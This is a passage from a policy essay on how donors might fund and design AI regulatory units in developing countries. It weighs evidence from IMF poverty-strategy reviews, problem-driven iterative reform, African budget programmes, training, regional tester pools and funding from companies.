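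The sample can be small. Suppose officials closed 100 complaints and wrongly dismissed 30 of them. An outsider who reopened ten at random would have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one bad decision. If officials had wrongly dismissed only ten, the chance would be about two in three. Officials who know that someone will reopen some cases have a reason to be careful with all of them.

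Demanding targets may also deter the weakest governments, as the payoff example showed, so a new unit's first-year target could be one published finding about one system. We know that form targets can hide failure, but we know much less about whether function targets produce better regulators.

### Grades instead of a verdict

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the lenders' joint staff assessments of PRSPs could reach a positive or negative conclusion but always reached a positive one, in standard wording. Hardly anyone outside a small circle of officials knew that the assessments existed. The office also compared countries on the World Bank's ratings of policies and institutions, and found that those with a PRSP had started out ahead of other low-income countries but had not improved any faster.

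They made six recommendations. Three were about the scheme itself:

- Governments should decide how to run their own planning and which documents to produce, and when.
- The lenders should care less about documents and more about how a government makes and carries out policy. Each government would choose its own benchmarks and publish them.
- Staff should replace the yes or no with a graduated public assessment. They should state their criteria, report what local groups and donors thought, and publish on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, whether or not the government had produced a new paper.

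The other three recommendations were that the IMF should explain its role in each country, promise specific help that it had the resources to give, and help governments work out how much aid to expect. The evaluators considered setting minimum standards for every country but rejected the idea because it would have added procedures.

When the IMF board discussed the report in July 2004, directors supported graduated assessments. But many thought that judging a country's decision-making went too far, and they objected to linking such judgements to loans. That September, IMF and World Bank staff announced that they would drop the standard conclusion when advisory notes replaced the assessments. In most cases the boards would also stop discussing the annual progress reports. The lenders removed the automatic approval without adopting the whole proposal, so later results don't show whether published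 benchmarks would have worked.

The World Bank and 14 governments that gave money directly to Mozambique's budget agreed with Mozambique's government on commitments for both sides, and they all reviewed these together every year. If Mozambique's government fell short, the donors would respond in proportion, and they would stop all payments only if it broke basic principles such as sound economic policy. The government used its existing report to parliament as its progress report.

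An AI unit could work under similar terms. If the treasury paid for only two of the three posts due in year 2, donors could hold back part of their money instead of closing the programme. An all-or-nothing condition would force them to either ignore the missing post or close the programme and put the inspectors out of work.

The evaluators suggested letting countries choose their own benchmarks, but a government can choose easy ones. WHO avoids this by using a common scale for medicines regulators, which suits a field where every regulator does much the same job. An AI regulator in a country whose police use facial recognition daily has different work from one in a country without it. It would make sense to ask every country about its regulator's mandate, budget, staff and decisions, and to let each choose the systems its regulator will examine.

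Governments may refuse public grades. Grading a government each year against its own promises is less embarrassing than a league table, but it is still more scrutiny than most governments now accept for AI.

### What national scores leave out

Even when a regulator is graded honestly, we may learn little from the grade about the people it is supposed to protect. Albayaydh and Flechais have helped to carry out assessments under the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, which countries and their partners have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors bring together officials, companies and civil society groups, and use what these participants report to score the country's institutions. A government can score well on public awareness because it ran a campaign, even if few people saw it or understood the language.

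The two researchers describe a household in Amman. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker may not know that the living room camera sends pictures to a phone she has never seen, and she could not name an authority to complain to if she wanted to. Her situation would not affect the country's national score.

AI indices have the same problem, and they also disagree with one another. A comparison of seven AI readiness indices found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 percent. A donor that picked countries by their scores could therefore get quite different lists depending on the index.

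Albayaydh and Flechais drew on their earlier fieldwork in Jordan and on studies from countries such as Kenya and China rather than collecting new data for the paper, so they have shown that the gap exists but not how large it is across countries. A donor could measure it cheaply with a random phone survey of 400 benefit claimants, which could estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share know that software helped decide their case and where they could complain. The regulator's grade could then depend partly on the result.

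Complaint counts will mislead if nobody does this. A unit in the capital may receive few complaints because the systems work well, or because the people they harm have never heard of the unit.

### Starting from a problem

Other reformers question whether donors should begin with an institution at all. *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012) proposed that aid should help officials solve problems they have chosen themselves, instead of importing solutions that worked elsewhere. Under this approach, officials should be free to experiment and should learn from results as they go, without waiting for a final evaluation. Many people across government should take part, because a handful of outside experts cannot make a reform acceptable or practical.

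In *Building capability by delivering results* (2015), Andrews, Pritchett and colleagues turned this into a cycle of six steps:

1. Local officials describe a problem that they feel and what it would look like if they solved it. They form a group and find somewhere to start.
2. The group chooses its first actions.
3. Members carry them out and answer to one another for what they promised.
4. The group reviews what it achieved, what it learned and what got in the way.
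5. It tells others about its early results, to win more support and more authority to act.
6. It asks whether the problem is solved. If so, the group thinks about spreading the solution. If not, it uses what it learned to change its ideas and starts again.

The first step is the hardest for outsiders to follow, because people often describe a problem as the lack of a particular solution. "Ghana has no AI authority" is an example, and it leads straight to creating one. If the problem is instead "Importers at Tema wait days to contest a value set by software", the solution might be an authority, a faster appeals panel, or a rule that customs officers must give reasons.

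The method's inventors give an example from Mozambique. Between 2007 and 2012, donors supported a project that spent millions of dollars on a case management system for the justice sector without producing one. In 2013 the justice minister asked for help. Advisers asked her what problem she needed to solve and whether she would let a team from the sector work on it. The team ran into the same shortages and political tensions that had stopped earlier projects, and changed its approach as it went. After six months it had only a spreadsheet, but officials could use the data in it to prepare the budget.

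#### Evidence from successful reforms

Andrews (2013), in *Explaining positive deviance in public sector reforms in development*, tested the idea on 30 successful reforms from a collection at Princeton University. At least two graduate students read each case study and scored statements about it from 1 to 5. The statement that a problem had motivated the reform averaged 4.2, while the statement that its content was fully known at the start averaged 2.4. Trial and error averaged 3.4, and following a complete plan averaged 2.3. In 28 of the 30 cases, the final design mixed ideas from several sources.

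However, all 30 reforms had succeeded. If failed reforms also tend to start from a problem, starting from one does not explain success, and Andrews acknowledged that the sample could not settle this. He also helped invent the method. Some of the successes, such as Kenya's open data project, seem to have followed a plan. In 18 cases the students agreed that people had both a problem and a proposal for solving it, compared with seven where people had a problem but did not really know what to do. A government can therefore look at a foreign AI law early on, as long as officials are free to change what they take from it.

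#### Evidence from six finance ministries

A better test came from the Collaborative Africa Budget Reform Initiative (CABRI), an intergovernmental organisation for African ministries of finance, budget and planning. In 2018 it used the method with teams from six countries, each working for eight months on a budget problem its government had chosen. *Interim Evaluation of the CABRI Building PFM Capabilities programme* (Lawson, Hegarty and colleagues, 2020) found real progress in the Central African Republic, Lesotho and Liberia, but the teams from Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Nigeria got stuck.

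Each successful team had a senior official who cared about the problem and had enough influence to protect the team. Each had also defined the problem well, and its members had a clear mandate and enough time for the work.

The evaluators called success in three of six countries impressive because 40 to 70 percent of ordinary aid projects for public sector reform fail. But a 50 percent failure rate is within that range. Their better argument is that the teams had only eight months and worked in difficult places. Six countries are also too few to tell a good method from an average one.

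Lawson and Harris (2023), in *Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea*, looked at the same six countries and found that reforms progressed more slowly where they needed support from senior politicians. They also cite another critic, Allen, who thought the method took a lot of local staff's time and might be a technical answer to political problems. That is a serious worry for AI oversight, since an inspector may have to tell a minister to switch a system off.

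Evidence for politically aware aid more broadly is no better. Green (2019), in *What does the evidence tell us about 'thinking and working politically'*, described a review of 44 case studies. The researchers who did the review complained that much of the evidence was anecdotal and came from successes that insiders had picked. The method is a sensible way to choose an AI unit's first cases, but it is not yet proven as a way to build a regulator.

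### How much freedom to give the people on the spot

Officials can only change course if their funders allow it. For his book *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), Dan Honig, who studies public management, collected data on more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies and compared pairs of projects in detail. He concluded that agencies often do better when field staff can use their own judgement, particularly where conditions are unpredictable and results are hard to measure. Discretion matters much less when headquarters can easily check the work, as with building a road.

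Unlike road building, AI oversight deals with systems that change quickly, and the harm an inspector prevents is hard to measure. Honig's argument therefore suggests that donors in this field should give their local staff room to make their own decisions.

That advice conflicts with the case for function targets. Field staff who must report 16 inspections every year will arrange 16 inspections, even if one long investigation of a benefits system would do more good. Donors can reduce the conflict by discussing the numbers with the unit instead of using them to calculate payments. If the unit completed nine inspections, someone who knows the work would ask why, and "we spent five months on the benefits system" would be a good answer. Payments could depend on fixed obligations, such as whether the government has paid its share of the salaries.

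This requires staff who stay long enough to judge the answer. Field staff with discretion may also go easy on a friendly but idle regulator to avoid spoiling a good relationship. An outside review of some decisions, like the sample of complaints, would guard against that.

A budget can prevent the flexibility that a project document promises. Devpolicy's *Learnings from setting up large scale adaptive management programs* (2025) describes three aid programmes designed to adapt as they went. One had allocated most of its budget in advance, which greatly limited how staff could respond to new opportunities, and another could hardly move money at all. The third had plenty of flexibility, but its staff struggled to build relationships with a new government. For an AI unit, donors could fix the money for salaries and wait to decide how to spend the training and equipment money until the inspectors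 have finished a few cases.

### One or two sectors, and longer training

A new unit could begin by supervising AI in a few sectors, such as customs and health, rather than across the whole economy. The same inspectors would then see similar systems repeatedly and get better at judging them. Fewer officials would also have to change their habits at once, and African budget reforms tended to stall when many had to.

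According to Okolo and Raji, Nigeria's main AI bill requires officials to assess risks but does not sort AI systems into levels of risk as the EU does. A regulator would find it difficult to cover everything, because it would have no guidance on where to look first.

An oversight unit that starts with only a few sectors may miss the worst harm. One that spends three years on customs, for example, will miss a faulty system in a hospital. The unit should therefore have legal power over every sector and accept urgent complaints from any of them, but plan its own inspections in only one or two. Donors should be careful about who picks those sectors, because a government may offer the ones where it has nothing to hide. The case for starting narrow is reasonable but indirect, because it rests on research about other reforms.

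Biosafety officials got four-day training workshops, and evaluators later asked for longer courses for specialists. Lawson and colleagues recommended that CABRI lengthen its programme from 8 months to 20, work with fewer countries, and give more coaching to teams that got stuck. Officials from all six countries said their skills had improved, even where the reform had stalled. An AI inspector could learn the same way, by working through a real case with someone who has done it before.

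Trained staff can leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and large companies pay more than governments can. But most inspectors don't need to be top researchers. They need to read a contract, test whether a system makes more mistakes for one group than another, and write a decision that survives an appeal. Training people who already have civil service careers, such as auditors, would probably lead to fewer departures than hiring young engineers.

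Countries could share the rarest skills. CABRI, which belongs to African governments, shows how this can work by supporting officials from one country after another. Its March 2024 workshop in Cape Town brought together teams from Benin, Guinea, Lesotho and Nigeria, according to CABRI's *Building public finance capabilities in Africa 2023 2024*. A similar regional group of AI testers could help national regulators, who would still make the decisions. With invented figures again, four testers at $60,000 each would cost $240,000 a year. Split among eight countries, that would be $30,000 each, adding a tenth to the cost of the 12-person unit.

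A regional group would need governments to let outsiders test sensitive systems, and some would refuse. Payments can also fall behind more easily when they come from eight treasuries instead of one. Donors might end up funding the group indefinitely, in which case oversight would still depend on aid. This is probably the least tested of the ideas here, so it would be good to start with a small pilot on a shared problem, such as software that many customs offices buy.

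### Money from the companies

Companies can fund regulators when governments lack the money. Google committed $2.1 million to a fund supporting Nigeria's AI strategy, enough to pay for the hypothetical unit for seven years. A regulator with no budget would find such an offer hard to refuse, and the gift hard to ignore when handling a complaint about the donor.

A complete ban on company money would go too far, since medicines regulators have long charged for applications and inspections. It matters who decides the amount, because a company can threaten to withdraw a grant, free software or a trip to its headquarters, but not a fee that the law sets for every company of a certain size. A simple rule would be to accept charges fixed by law and refuse voluntary gifts from anyone the unit could investigate. Companies could still explain their products to inspectors, provided that the regulator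 publishes a record of the meetings.

Fines should also go to the treasury, not to the regulator. Nigeria's data protection commission fined Meta $32.8 million, enough to fund the unit for more than a century. A regulator that kept such fines would have a reason to pursue rich companies and ignore government departments, which may be doing more harm.

This choice has less direct evidence than the others, because nobody has compared AI regulators by how they are funded. The argument for it is mainly about incentives. Following the rule also has little downside, except for a regulator that would otherwise have no funding.

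### Less aid, and governments that prefer weak oversight

Aid budgets are shrinking, so donors may be unable to commit to five years of support. A gradual handover is less vulnerable to this than most projects are. If donors left the invented unit after year 2 and the government kept to its own schedule, the unit would have six inspectors in year 3 and nine in year 4. The unit would be weakened but would survive, whereas the seven small bodies would have closed before then.

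Having less money is also a reason for donors to help fewer countries. UNEP's biosafety project cost about $39 million and reached 123 countries. At the hypothetical price, that would cover the donors' share of an AI unit in 52 countries. Leaving out more than half the countries is a serious drawback, and donors will find it embarrassing, but a country that gets only a document may be no better protected than one that gets nothing.

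The hardest case is a government that gains from weak oversight, perhaps because it uses AI to watch its opponents or because its ministers have friends who sell the systems. Such a government could accept every design described here and still keep oversight weak. It could fill the 12 posts with loyal staff, pay them on time and publish decisions about harmless chatbots. The reopened complaints would look fine, because nobody would dare to complain about the police.

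Better targets cannot solve this, and neither can problem-driven reform, which depends on a senior official who wants the problem solved. A donor that suspects this situation should be prepared not to fund the office, because the office would let the government claim that somebody is checking. The donor could instead support people outside government. In Kenya, a civil society group took Worldcoin to court. That approach works only where courts can rule against the powerful, and the countries with the worst governments often lack such courts.

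Donors do control their own spending. When they pay for a health or benefits system that uses AI, they can insist on an independent test before it goes live, publish the result, and stop paying if the ministry ignores it. This would not leave a regulator in place when the aid ends, and it would not cover systems the government buys with its own money.
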